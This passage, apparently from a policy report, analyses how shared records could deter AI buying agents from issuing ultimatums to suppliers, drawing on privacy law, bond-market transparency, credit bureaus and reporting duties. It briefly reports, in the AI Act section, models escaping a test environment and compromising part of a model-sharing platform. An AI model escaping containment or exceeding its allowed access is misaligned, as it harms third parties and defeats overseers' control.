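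If the bracket maker sells its records to the bolt seller, a manufacturer that would pay 100 for bolts gains 50 by passing itself off as a low payer when it buys brackets. To prevent this, the bracket maker has to give high payers better terms worth 50, which costs it at least 30 per manufacturer on average. It can sell the information for at most 20, so it does better to promise privacy.

Calzolari and Pavan prove that complete privacy is best for the earlier seller, whatever the later one would pay for information, when three conditions hold:

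- the bracket maker has no stake of its own in whether the manufacturer buys bolts;
- manufacturers that value brackets more also value bolts more;
- the value of the bolt deal doesn't depend on whether the manufacturer bought the brackets.

If any condition fails, the bracket maker sometimes gains by disclosing, even if nobody pays it for the information. For example, bolts may be worth more to a manufacturer that already has the brackets. If the bolt maker learns who bought brackets, it may offer those customers a lower price, and the bracket maker can recover part of that benefit by charging more for brackets. Disclosure doesn't always hurt the buyer, who may get a discount it wouldn't otherwise have received.

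The three conditions fit a manufacturer's dealings with suppliers of unrelated parts fairly well, so those suppliers have good reason to keep prices and quantities out of a shared record. The theorem is much less relevant to ultimatums, because it concerns what a buyer is willing to pay, which even an honest buyer may want to hide, whereas an entry about a threat shows how the buyer behaves. Calzolari and Pavan expect similar considerations to apply to employers' references, accident histories passed between insurers, and credit bureaus. Firms in those markets do share some information about past conduct.

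Competing suppliers do not meet the condition of having no stake. If a bracket maker reports an ultimatum, a rival bracket maker might quote the manufacturer a higher price, which benefits the one that reported it. A bracket maker therefore has a commercial reason to report real threats and to exaggerate them.

### Published prices in the US bond market

The American corporate bond market is an example of regulators overriding a wish for secrecy. Customers mostly buy and sell these bonds through dealers instead of on an exchange, and before 2002 the market had no systematic public record of prices. In July 2002 the industry's self-regulator, now called FINRA, began publishing the price and size of trades through a system called TRACE. It started with large, safe bonds and added riskier and rarely traded ones in stages until February 2005.

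Dealers and their trade association objected that publishing trade prices would add little for popular bonds, whose prices follow those of US Treasuries. For rarely traded bonds, they expected it to shrink the profit margins that pay for holding inventory, because a dealer that had just bought a large block would have to resell it to customers who could see what it paid. They also expected compliance to burden small firms most.

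Bessembinder, Maxwell and Venkataraman (2005), in *Market Transparency, Liquidity Externalities, and Institutional Trading Costs in Corporate Bonds*, compared institutional trades before and after TRACE reporting began. They estimate that trading costs fell by about 50% for bonds TRACE covered and by 20% for bonds it did not yet cover. Large dealers lost market share, which gives little support to the fear that small firms would suffer most.

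Asquith, Covert and Pathak (2013), in *The Effects of Mandatory Transparency in Financial Market Design*, used data on trades that FINRA had collected but not published to compare bonds whose trades had just become public with bonds whose trades were still hidden. They find that the cost of a round trip, in which a dealer buys a bond and sells it on, fell by 18.5% across the later stages. They put the total saving in trading costs at about $605 million a year and the fall in dealers' revenue at about $695 million, so much of what dealers had earned from secrecy evidently came from their customers.

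The dealers were partly right about rarely traded bonds. In the last and riskiest group, costs fell by 22.9%, but the number of trades fell by 71.1%. The lost trades were mostly smaller than $100,000, the retail trades that supporters of TRACE had expected to grow. The total value traded didn't change significantly. *Transparency and the Corporate Bond Market* (2008) reports that dealers also became reluctant to hold bonds in inventory and stopped sharing their research with customers, and that some of their trading moved to bank loans and credit default swaps, a form of insurance against default.

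Publication may also have made prices less informative. *The Effects of Transparency on OTC Market making* (2021) finds that the extra yield on a company's bonds predicts default within two years significantly less well when trades are public. A likely reason is that investors do less research when everyone can see their trades. O'Hara and Zhou (2025), in *US Corporate Bond Markets*, conclude that the market is now cheaper and more transparent but worse at absorbing waves of selling. They attribute this to a wider shift from long relationships to one-off transactions, so TRACE is not the only cause.

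TRACE published bond prices without naming the dealers, so the evidence from it bears more on prices than on reputation. A record of ultimatums needs identities and can mostly do without prices. The bond evidence also suggests that publishing prices helped customers, whereas in Danish concrete it raised prices. Bond customers had been buying from dealers who knew far more than they did, while the concrete makers were a few sellers who could watch one another.

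FINRA's gradual approach to publishing bond trades would suit agent markets. It received reports of all trades but at first published only some. It also hid the exact size of trades above $5 million in safer bonds and $1 million in riskier ones. Until January 2006, it delayed publishing some large trades in the riskiest bonds by two or four business days.

### Ten suppliers and one flag

Removing prices and names from the record may not protect a supplier that reports an ultimatum. Suppose a buyer has ten suppliers, and the record shows only whether any of them has reported an ultimatum in the past year. The buyer's agent threatens one supplier on Monday, and on Wednesday the record changes from "no" to "yes". The buyer threatened only one supplier, so it knows who complained and can drop that supplier or delay its payments.

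If the buyer had threatened three suppliers and one had reported it, each would have a one-in-three chance of being the complainant. If it had threatened all ten, the chance would be one in ten. The flag therefore protects a complainant best when the buyer threatens all its suppliers, and gives no protection when the buyer threatens only one. A buyer could also threaten its suppliers one at a time and watch the record to see which ones report. If the record showed a count of complaints instead of a flag, the buyer could repeat the test after the first complaint.

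Other suppliers may also identify the complainant. If the flag is for castings and only two of the ten suppliers make them, each of those two can tell whether the other filed the complaint.

The operator could deliberately add errors so that nobody can be sure what a flag means. Suppose it shows the wrong flag a quarter of the time. A buyer that saw a 50% chance of a complaint from its supplier would still be 75% sure of one after seeing "yes". The wrong flags would also weaken deterrence. With q at 0.75 and f at 0.25, q − f is 0.5, which is too low to deter in the running example, even if every supplier reads the record.

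A better protection is for software to file every final demand automatically. The flag would then show that the buyer made a demand, without showing that any supplier had chosen to report it, so the buyer would have no complaint to punish.

### Append-only logs and the right to erasure

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, lets people have data about them erased in certain circumstances. It covers data about people, so an entry saying that one company threatened a supplier is not in itself personal data. The entry becomes personal data if it names the purchasing manager, or if the supplier is a sole trader.

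A log whose entries nobody can delete is an awkward place to keep personal data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the national privacy authorities, issued draft guidance on blockchains in April 2025 and published the final version, *Guidelines on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026), on 7 July. The EDPB says that technical impossibility does not excuse breaking the GDPR. It wants designers to plan for erasure from the start, and it advises against using blockchains where the purpose doesn't require them.

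The EDPB's guidance strongly discourages storing data in plain text. Encrypted data is still personal data. Deleting the key makes the text unreadable, but somebody may eventually break the encryption. The EDPB also counts a hash as personal data, even when the original text is stored elsewhere.

A simple hash of the ultimatum would be easy to reverse by guessing. With 20 possible suppliers, 100 percentages, 24 deadlines and 365 dates, an ordinary computer could hash all 17.5 million or so combinations in under a minute. Adding a long random number, known as a salt, to the text before hashing it makes guessing impractical as long as the salt stays secret. The EDPB generally considers hashes without a salt or a secret key insufficient on a public blockchain.

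A cryptographic commitment fixes a text without revealing it, and the holder can later prove what the text was by revealing it together with a secret value. If the scheme is perfectly hiding, the commitment becomes useless once the holder deletes both, because nothing can then link the commitment to the text.

In the eight-entry log, the operator could erase the text of the ultimatum, keep its hash of 63, and leave the root unchanged at 74. All the proofs would still work, but later suppliers would see only the hash. The EDPB writes that a transaction treated this way loses its meaning and serves only to check the integrity of the others.

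After threatening a sole trader, the manufacturer might exploit this by paying the trader to request erasure. Storing personal details separately from the manufacturer's conduct could prevent that, because deleting the trader's name would leave the manufacturer's demand, its deadline and the outcome in place. But if the manufacturer were also a sole trader, the whole entry would be personal data, and whoever ran the record would need a strong enough reason to keep it.

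The conflict is mainly with permanent storage, which a reputation record doesn't need. If every ultimatum reached the record and every supplier read it, the buying agent would still lose about 102 from an entry that disappeared after 15 further deals, slightly more than the 100 it gained from the ultimatum. In a less complete record, keeping entries for 60 deals instead of forever raises the required q × r only from 0.53 to 0.55. The EDPB asks for a retention period based on purpose and doesn't accept the lifetime of the blockchain as the default. A reputation record can meet that requirement.

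Public access is harder to justify. Article 25 of the GDPR requires that personal data not be open by default to an indefinite number of people without the individual's intervention. The EDPB accepts public blockchains only where public access is necessary for at least one purpose, and it prefers permissioned ones, where an authority decides who may read or write. Whoever runs a record meant for 20 suppliers would struggle to show that everybody else needs to see it.

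A later entry can sometimes correct a mistake in the record, for example by withdrawing a false accusation, but in other cases the law requires erasure. If a smart contract confiscated a sole trader's bond and the GDPR's rules on automated decisions applied, the trader would have the right to human intervention and could contest the decision, even after the contract had run.

In its report on the public consultation, the EDPB (2026) rejected requests to exempt some public blockchains because they are decentralised, and requests to recognise particular cryptographic methods as fully compliant. Some respondents had complained that the guidelines would ban Bitcoin. The board clarified that wallet addresses, event logs and other traces on a blockchain may be personal data if they help identify somebody.

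It is still unclear when a hash stops being personal data. The EU's highest court has ruled on a case in which the Single Resolution Board, which handles failing banks, gave the consultancy Deloitte survey responses with codes in place of names. Following that ruling, the EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation treat the same data as personal for one holder and possibly anonymous for another, according to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). On that view, a salted hash of the ultimatum might be personal data for the supplier that holds the text but not for a stranger reading the log. Slaughter and May's *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain* criticises the EDPB for not explaining when hashing is enough.

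According to William Fry's *The EDPB's Anonymisation Standard*, one test in the anonymisation draft is whether anyone can draw a specific and meaningful inference. The flag in the ten-supplier example would probably fail this test if the threatened supplier were a sole trader. The European Commission has also proposed aligning the definition of personal data with the court's ruling, and the National Law Review reports that the EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor expressed marked unease about this in February 2026.

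### Proving one fact without showing the rest

Selective disclosure means proving one fact from a record without showing the rest. A simple version hashes each of the seven fields of a receipt separately, with its own salt, and has both firms sign the list of hashes. To show a new supplier the deadline and the outcome, the holder sends those two fields, their salts and the signed list. The supplier hashes the two fields, finds the results in the list, and checks the signatures, without learning anything about the price.

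The holder decides which receipts to show, though, and the manufacturer would choose the deals in which it was most courteous. Hiding a field can also be revealing, since a supplier that sees everything except the stated consequence will suspect a threat. Because the signed list looks the same to every reader, two suppliers that compare what they received can tell that they saw the same deal.

A zero-knowledge proof can cover many entries at once. It lets someone prove that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. The manufacturer might want to prove that it has "no unresolved breach in the last 100 dealings". Its software would take the 100 entries and the log's signed root and produce a short proof that:

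- all 100 entries are in the log under the manufacturer's name;
- their deal numbers run consecutively up to the latest one in the log;
- none of them records a breach that is still unresolved.

A supplier could check the proof against the root without seeing any of the entries. Allen and colleagues say that checking such a proof usually takes much less work than repeating the computation. They also warn that people in cryptocurrency often call proofs "zero-knowledge" when they are only compact, so a designer has to check that the chosen proof hides the entries.

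The proof is worth little if entries are missing. Suppose the manufacturer breaks 4% of its agreements at random. If every deal reached the log, the chance that 100 deals contained no breach would be about 2%. If the manufacturer kept three-quarters of its breaches off the log and numbered only the deals it filed, the chance that 100 logged deals were clean would be about 35%. It could then wait for a clean stretch before approaching new suppliers, who could not detect the hidden breaches from a valid proof.

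The wording of the statement also matters. The buying agent's ultimatum broke no contract, so it wouldn't count as a breach, and a buyer could turn a real breach into a resolved one by paying the victim a small settlement. Suppliers, or a body that represents them, should therefore choose one statement that applies to every buyer. If readers could choose freely, a supplier might ask about the last 99 deals and then the last 100, and learn from a change in the answer that the oldest deal was the bad one.

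Secure hardware can also answer questions without opening the record. A protected part of a chip can hold the entries, run an approved program on them and release only the result. Allen and colleagues compare it to a black box that conceals everything by default and reveals selected data to certain users. The manufacturer wouldn't have to produce the proofs itself, and the program could limit how often each supplier asks. But users have to trust the hardware, and it can't correct a false entry. Allen and colleagues explain that when a trusted computer fetches data from a website, it can show where the data came from but not whether it is true.

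Delayed publication is the simplest compromise. If the operator publishes all new entries together at the end of each month, the buyer can't connect a flag to a particular day, though it still knows whom it threatened that month. Delay also protects prices and plans, which lose their value to rivals over time. But it weakens the record. For an agent that closes one deal a week, a delay of four weeks raises the required q × r from 0.53 to about 0.65, and a delay of eight weeks raises it to about 0.79. With a delay of a full quarter, no record is enough.

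## Getting the parties to report, by duty and by reward

Rules about who may read the record make no difference if nobody reports Monday's ultimatum. The manufacturer won't report it voluntarily, and the threatened supplier may keep quiet for fear of losing the account. Governments can require firms to report, or the operator of the record can reward them for doing so. Existing AI law mostly relies on requirements, but the reports go to regulators, so the other 19 suppliers never see them.

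### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, requires record-keeping for "high-risk" systems. Under *Article 12*, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their life, so that people can spot risks and monitor how they run. *Article 19* requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system.

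These logs are operator traces that must be kept for at least six months. A regulator can ask for them but a supplier can't, so segmentation remains. Six months is also shorter than the year between many contract renewals, so the manufacturer could delete its log of the ultimatum before the supplier next negotiates.

The logs might not show the threat clearly either. Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper on high-risk systems that work alongside people, argues that typical logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls fall short of what Article 12 requires. It argues that many serious failures come from breakdowns in delegation and oversight, which such logs miss.

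The manufacturer probably wouldn't have to keep any of these logs. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists recruitment, credit assessment, insurance pricing, education and law enforcement among the high-risk areas, but not ordinary purchasing. The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* puts most AI in the Act's minimal-risk tier. The Act would therefore require logs for an agent that screens job applicants but not for one that threatens bracket suppliers.

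Even the high-risk duties don't apply yet. An amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026 and reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed Articles 12, 19 and 26. These articles will apply from 2 December 2027 to sensitive uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 73 requires a provider to report a serious incident to the national market surveillance authority within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is 10 days if somebody has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete. The provider must then investigate, and must tell the authority before altering the system in any way that could hide the cause.

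The Omnibus didn't postpone Article 73, but the article applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define those start on the later dates, so it probably binds nobody before December 2027. Guidance on the article was due in August 2025. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) announced a draft that September, but in 2026 the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* still listed the final version as unpublished.

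A deployer that spots a serious incident must inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If a forced discount counted as a serious incident, which is very unlikely, the manufacturer would have to report it to its agent's provider and a regulator, but not to its bracket suppliers.

One provision does inform the public by requiring the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement arm, to publish its decisions on breaches, with the parties' names and any penalties. However, the Office mainly supervises systems whose maker also built the underlying model, and it has power over a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the provider's group. A published decision would therefore normally name the software company, not the manufacturer.

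A separate duty covers the most capable general-purpose models. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the first report is due within two to 15 days, depending on the harm, followed by updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed this to the public and to the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the law covered this incident but may not cover future ones. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred and where they had affected the EU.

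### American laws and technical standards

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to warn an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law exempts these reports from public-records requests and provides for anonymised yearly summaries. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require similar reports to the state within 72 hours. Both laws cover events such as deaths after a developer loses control of a model, so a supplier would learn nothing about a buyer from either.

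Some laws require one side of a dealing to inform the other. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to notify workers and applicants when they use AI in decisions such as hiring. Applicants learn from the notice that a system is in use, but not how it treated earlier applicants.

New York City goes further, requiring employers that use automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit and publish a summary. Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* and found audit reports from only 18. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, so a missing report doesn't prove a breach, but this discretion also makes the duty a weak source of entries.

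Technical standards add little. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which is voluntary, recommends telling affected communities about incidents. Those communities could include a threatened supplier but would rarely include the next supplier. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, covers event logs and a plan for telling a system's users about incidents. ISO/IEC 24970, a standards project on AI system logging, covers what a system records about its own operation. None of these requires a firm to show its log to other firms' agents. The proposal for linked audit records that the IETF declined to take up in July 2026 came closer, but it was meant for auditors.

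A legal duty to report can inform later suppliers. In Britain, large companies have had to report twice a year since 2017 how long they take to pay suppliers, and the government publishes the figures online. Failing to report is a criminal offence. Any supplier can look up a large manufacturer's record before quoting. A similar report on bargaining would have to count final demands as well as late payments.

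### A judge whom traders pay to consult

Rewards can prompt complaints without a regulator. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) models how medieval merchants at the Champagne fairs in France might have kept strangers honest. A private judge, the "law merchant", keeps a list of traders who have refused to pay damages, but he can't seize goods or imprison anyone.

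1. Before trading, each side may pay the judge a fee to learn whether the other has an unpaid judgment.
2. The two trade, and each either deals honestly or cheats.
3. A victim may pay to bring a complaint, but only if it consulted the judge in the first step.
4. If the complaint is valid, the judge awards damages.
5. The cheat pays, or refuses and goes on the list for good.

Suppose an honest trade earns each side 10, cheating an honest partner earns 15, a query costs 1 and a complaint costs 3. Traders pay for the query because they can't complain without it, and a partner who knows they can't complain will cheat them. Victims complain as long as the damages exceed 3. A cheater pays the damages because later partners will consult the judge and won't deal honestly with a debtor. If it refused, it would lose the 9 it nets on every later trade, which totals 9 × 19 = 171 if it values each trade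 at 0.95 of the one before.

Damages, J, must be large enough to make cheating unprofitable and complaining worthwhile, but not so large that the cheat would rather refuse. In general,

(h − Q) × d/(1 − d) ≥ J ≥ the larger of a − h and C,

where h is the gain from honest trade, a the gain from cheating, Q the query fee and C the cost of complaining. Here J can be anything from 5 to 171. The system breaks down only when d falls below about 0.36.

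The list reveals very little about anyone's business, since a trader that cheats and then pays damages has a clean entry. Later traders can't tell it from an honest one, so the damages have to deter cheating.

A marketplace could apply the method to the manufacturer if it first banned certain ultimatums, since an ultimatum isn't cheating in the ordinary sense. If suppliers win damages for 80% of ultimatums, the award, like an arbiter's penalty, has to exceed $125,000 to deter the manufacturer. If 70% of suppliers consult the judge, refusing to pay costs the manufacturer 70% of $190,000, or $133,000, so an award of $130,000 would work. If only 60% consulted the judge, refusing would cost $114,000, and the manufacturer would refuse to pay any award large enough to deter it.

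The restraint condition still requires q × r to exceed 0.53. The law merchant raises both q and r, because damages give victims a reason to complain and the right to damages gives traders a reason to check.

The model assumes that the judge always discovers the truth, which is much easier with signed demands than with telephone calls. Milgrom, North and Weingast also consider a judge who demands bribes, and find that the prospect of losing fees can keep him honest. Edwards and Ogilvie (2012) dispute the history in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, arguing that the rulers' own courts and officials enforced contracts at the fairs. If they are right, the fairs are weak evidence that a private list can work without a government behind it.

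### Credit bureaus that answer only contributors

Credit bureaus let lenders that report their customers' repayment histories consult the histories other lenders have sent. Many bureaus apply reciprocity, so a lender gets back only the kind of data it supplies. Trade credit bureaus collect similar reports from suppliers on how promptly business customers pay.

Credit bureau members typically send regular files covering all their accounts instead of choosing which incidents to report. This suits a supplier that a manufacturer has threatened, because the manufacturer can't accuse it of singling out a customer. A bureau that records agents' bargaining could require each member's software to send every closing statement or none.

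Doblas-Madrid and Minetti (2013), in *Sharing Information in the Credit Market*, studied an American business credit bureau that lenders joined at different times. Late payments and defaults fell after lenders joined, especially among firms that lenders otherwise knew little about. Lenders chose when to join, so some of the change may have other causes, but the result fits the idea that borrowers repay more reliably when other lenders can see their records.

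Padilla and Pagano (2000), in *Sharing Default Information as a Borrower Discipline Device*, found that sharing only defaults can discipline borrowers more than sharing everything, because one default does little harm to a borrower that lenders know is sound. This is another reason to keep a manufacturer's payment history apart from its record in bargaining.

Members may also distort what they send. Giannetti, Liberti and Sturgess (2017), in *Information Sharing and Rating Manipulation*, studied banks that had to share their credit ratings with competitors through a public registry. Before the ratings became visible, banks marked down good borrowers they wanted to keep and marked up weak borrowers whose other lenders might panic. A supplier could likewise give its best customer a poor report to put off rivals. Ratings are easier to distort than facts such as a deadline in a signed message.

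Competition law limits how suppliers may use a shared file. In *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925), the Supreme Court allowed cement makers to exchange information about customers' credit, partly because they hadn't agreed on how to treat those customers. If all 20 suppliers promised to raise their quotes after an ultimatum, that would be much harder to defend.

### What firms learned from sharing security incidents

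Companies could help one another by reporting the cyberattacks they suffer, and many countries encourage them to. In the United States, industry groups called Information Sharing and Analysis Centers collect such reports from members that join voluntarily. *On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information Sharing* (Naghizadeh and Liu, 2016) explains why members withhold reports. Announcing a breach tends to lower a firm's share price and drive away customers, and writing the report takes staff time. A firm may also gain customers if it stays silent and the same attack hits a competitor.

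They model this as a prisoner's dilemma with many players. Suppose that in a 20-member group, each report gives every other member 1 point and takes 10 from the member that files it. If everyone reports, each member gets 19 − 10 = 9 points. A member that stays silent while the others report gets 19, so each prefers to stay silent. If they all do, they all get nothing.

Naghizadeh and Liu show that firms can still sustain full disclosure if they are patient enough, interact repeatedly, and get some signal of who is holding back. The signal can be a public rating of each firm's reports, or the firms' own suspicions about one another, shared on a common platform. Neither has to be accurate every time.

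If silent members are expelled, the assessor who identifies them might not need to be very accurate. Membership is worth 9 a round, so at d = 0.95 future membership is worth 171. Silence saves 10, so the assessor needs to catch a silent member only about 6% of the time to deter silence. If it also wrongly expels 2% of honest members each round, it has to catch about 10%.

A supplier that reports a manufacturer's ultimatum mainly exposes the manufacturer, whereas a firm that reports a cyberattack exposes its own weakness. Suppliers should therefore lose less public standing by reporting, but the manufacturer may retaliate. The manufacturer also gains nothing from joining a group that collects complaints about it, so the group would hear only the suppliers' side.

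### Duty and reward compared

| | Legal duty | Paid judge | Members' pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the cost | Every firm under the duty, and the taxpayer | Traders that consult the judge, and cheats | Members, mostly in data |
| Likely false reports | Silence and vague filings | Complaints invented to win damages | Reports slanted to keep good customers |
| Speed | Days or weeks today; seconds if software files | Instant answers, but slow judgments | As often as members send files |
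| Who escapes | Firms abroad or outside the definition | Buyers whose victims need them too much to sue | Buyers whose suppliers have no wish to read |

Rewards for reporting suit suppliers, which have information to sell and quotes to protect. Rewards do little to make a buyer record its own threats, so the case for a legal duty is strongest for buyers. Buyers will comply only if somebody checks. An open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, likewise criticises the AI Act for basing its most demanding obligations on what providers declare about themselves.

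Requiring reports could also do more harm than good. Naghizadeh and Liu cite a model by Laube and Böhme in which mandatory breach reports, backed by audits and fines, improve welfare only under certain conditions, including that firms depend heavily on one another's security and that disclosure costs them little. Automatic filing would keep that cost low for AI agents. Suppliers of the same manufacturer also share an interest in knowing how it bargains, so a duty to report is more promising among them than in a market of one-off deals between strangers.

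### What a reporting duty would specify

As a trigger for reporting, "serious incident" is too high a bar for bargaining and leaves too much to the firm's judgment. Software could instead recognise a final demand by its parts, for example a deadline under 24 hours combined with a stated penalty beyond losing the present order. A buyer could word a demand to avoid this test, so a second trigger should be based on results, such as an account closing or a price falling by more than 10% within a day of the buyer's message. Some of these cases will be innocent, since a buyer of fresh fish has good reason to want an answer by noon, so the entry should state what happened without calling it misconduct.

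The sender should have the duty to report, because its software has the details of a demand as soon as it makes one. The supplier should have the right to file but no obligation to, because otherwise the law would punish victims who were too afraid to report.

Legal deadlines assume that people do the reporting. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, requires a first warning within 24 hours of a serious problem and a fuller notice within 72, according to Mondaq's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe*. The table shows, for two agents, the q × r that would deter the ultimatum under such deadlines. One agent closes a deal a week and values each at 0.95 of the one before. The other closes a deal every hour, day and night, and values each at 0.99 of the one before.

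| Entry appears | One deal a week | One deal an hour |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| After 24 hours | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| After 72 hours | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| After 15 days | 0.58 | No record is enough |

The faster agent could also send 24 more ultimatums during the first day, so a bare entry should be filed when the agent sends an ultimatum. A full account could follow within 72 hours. Article 73 already accepts an incomplete first report.

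The parties have to send the entry to the shared record, just as bond dealers report their trades to a system that publishes them. A regulator could hold the original messages instead of an arbiter, but sending everything only to the regulator would repeat the weakness of the AI Act.

To deter hiding, a fine must exceed the gain divided by the chance of being caught. If audits find one missing entry in ten, the fine for hiding an ultimatum that earned $100,000 must exceed $1 million. If one act in 10,000 is hidden, a random check of 300 receipts has a 3% chance of finding it, so the fine would have to exceed $3.3 million.

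Paying the supplier to report may be cheaper than auditing. If a buyer failed to file, the supplier could reclaim the discount plus half as much again, or $150,000 in this case. Buyers would then lose money on unfiled ultimatums, on average, if more than two-thirds of threatened suppliers claimed successfully. The supplier should have to produce the signed demand or similar evidence, because an award that large would also attract false claims.

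The manufacturer should be able to put its own account in the entry's dispute field. Waiting for the manufacturer's reply before publishing the entry would reward delay, so the entry should be published at once and marked "awaiting reply".

American credit law offers a model for disputes. When a consumer challenges an entry, the bureau must investigate, usually within 30 days, and delete what it can't verify. In the running example, a false entry costs the agent $10,000 on each deal, so over 30 days it would cost an agent that deals weekly about $40,000 and one that deals hourly far more. An arbiter should therefore be able to suspend a disputed entry within hours if its submitter can't produce a signed message.

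## Keeping dealings on the record when both sides would rather leave it

If one firm keeps a deal off the log, an auditor can still discover it as long as the other firm holds a signed receipt. But if the manufacturer and the supplier agree to negotiate by telephone, or through a service that logs nothing, no receipt exists. This is off-record dealing, in which both sides move to a channel the shared record doesn't cover.

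### When leaving pays both sides

Suppose the manufacturer places an order worth $200,000. Putting it on the record costs the two firms $4,000 in fees, and keeping it secret would be worth $3,000 to them, because rivals could learn nothing from it. The record protects them if one side breaks the agreement. If there is a 5% chance of a breach, and a breach would destroy the whole value of the order, that protection is worth $10,000. This is more than the $7,000 they would gain by going off the record, so they stay on it.

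After some successful orders the two firms trust each other, and they put the chance of a breach at 2%. The protection is now worth only 4, so they leave. In general, they stay as long as

p × V ≥ F + S,

where p is the chance of a breach, V the value of the deal, F the fee and S the value of secrecy. With these numbers they leave once p falls below 3.5%.

A supplier's estimate of the risk that a buyer will break a deal can fall quickly. Suppose a quarter of all buyers break one deal in five and the rest never break any. A new buyer then has a 5% chance of breaking its first deal. After three clean deals, the supplier should put the chance that the buyer breaks the next one at about 2.9%.

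The two firms needn't benefit equally from leaving the record, because one can pay the other to leave. If only the supplier valued the protection and only the manufacturer saved the 7, the manufacturer could offer a price 5.5 higher and both would gain.

The condition also omits the other 19 suppliers, who lose a source of warnings when the deal leaves the record but have no say in the decision.

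If 70% of suppliers read the record, an entry about an ultimatum would cost the manufacturer 133 in worse terms later. Secrecy is therefore worth far more to it than the 10 that protection is worth on an ordinary deal, and no reduction in fees would keep the conversation on the record. The supplier may agree to go off the record without knowing why, because the buying agent can suggest a call about next year's volumes and make the threat once the call has begun.

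### A trial of trust on a freelance marketplace

Gu and Zhu tested whether trust drives people off a platform in a randomised trial on an online marketplace for freelance work. *Trust and Disintermediation* reports that clients were more likely to hire high-quality freelancers when the marketplace increased trust. When trust was high enough, more of the dealing also moved off the marketplace, and this offset the revenue gained from the extra hiring. ("Disintermediation" is economists' word for cutting out the middleman.)

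Gu and Zhu (2018), in *A Randomized Control Trial of User Trust on an Online Two-Sided Marketplace*, registered what appears to be the same trial. It ran from 13 February to 10 March 2015 and covered more than 10,000 people, with over 5,000 in each group. Enache and Rhodes (2025), in *Platform Disintermediation with Repeated Transactions*, report that high-quality freelancers worked 13% fewer hours when the marketplace displayed freelancers' past satisfaction scores.

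Random assignment makes this good evidence that the scores caused the drop, but why they did is less certain. The marketplace could count only hours that went through its own system, and a well-rated freelancer might also raise her rates and choose to work less. Gu and Zhu registered the trial three years after it ended, with total charges as the main outcome, so the registration adds little protection against selective reporting.

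The result is a problem for anyone who builds a reputation record, because strangers use the record to find out whom they can trust and then have less reason to keep using it. Counterparts may be most willing to deal outside the record with an agent that has an excellent one.

### How often people leave

Estimates of how much dealing leaves a platform vary widely, partly because researchers usually have to infer it. Xie and Zhu (2022), in *Platform Leakage*, measured it more directly on Lalamove, a Chinese app that matches customers with van and truck drivers. In 2019 Lalamove introduced a 15% commission in 33 cities for drivers who didn't pay a monthly subscription. Xie and Zhu counted a cancelled job as a private deal if the driver's GPS still showed the van at the pickup point and the destination at the agreed time, and the customer had completed no similar job.

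Astashkina, Bray and colleagues (2022), in *A Disquieting Lack of Evidence for Disintermediation in a Home-Cleaning Platform*, also used location data, checking whether cleaners returned to clients' homes outside booked hours. *Measuring Seller Response to Buyer-initiated Disintermediation* (2023) describes an experiment in which undercover buyers asked sellers on a service platform to deal privately.

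| Market | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese cargo deliveries | Drivers' GPS tracks after cancelled jobs | Private deals rose from 3.9% to 7.9% of jobs after the commission |
| Home cleaning, Astashkina and colleagues | Cleaners' distance from clients' homes | At most one relationship in 83 |
| Cleaning in Europe, a 2022 study that Enache and Rhodes cite | An estimate of lost bookings | The platform would have hosted 24% more cleanings |
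| A service platform | Undercover buyers' proposals | 51.7% of sellers were willing to leave |
| A freelance marketplace, in a business-school case that Xie and Zhu cite | The case's own estimate | About 90% of transactions that began there |

The undercover experiment measured willingness to deal off the record, which is easier to express than to act on. The two cleaning results are harder to reconcile with each other. A designer therefore can't assume that dealings will leave the record as often as they do in another market, and needs to measure the rate in their own.

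Inconvenience is one reason most of the Chinese deliveries stayed on the platform. Xie and Zhu estimate that the effort and risk of leaving were equivalent to ¥20 to ¥25 for a driver and a customer on a typical job, more than the average commission of ¥16.50. The driver had to persuade the customer and collect the money, and the customer could no longer follow the van in the app. On average, drivers passed about half the saved commission on to customers.

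Leaving the record would probably be much easier for AI agents than for drivers, because agents can propose another channel, agree on a discount and open the connection in seconds. They may therefore leave for savings that a driver wouldn't bother with.

### Bankers' private phones

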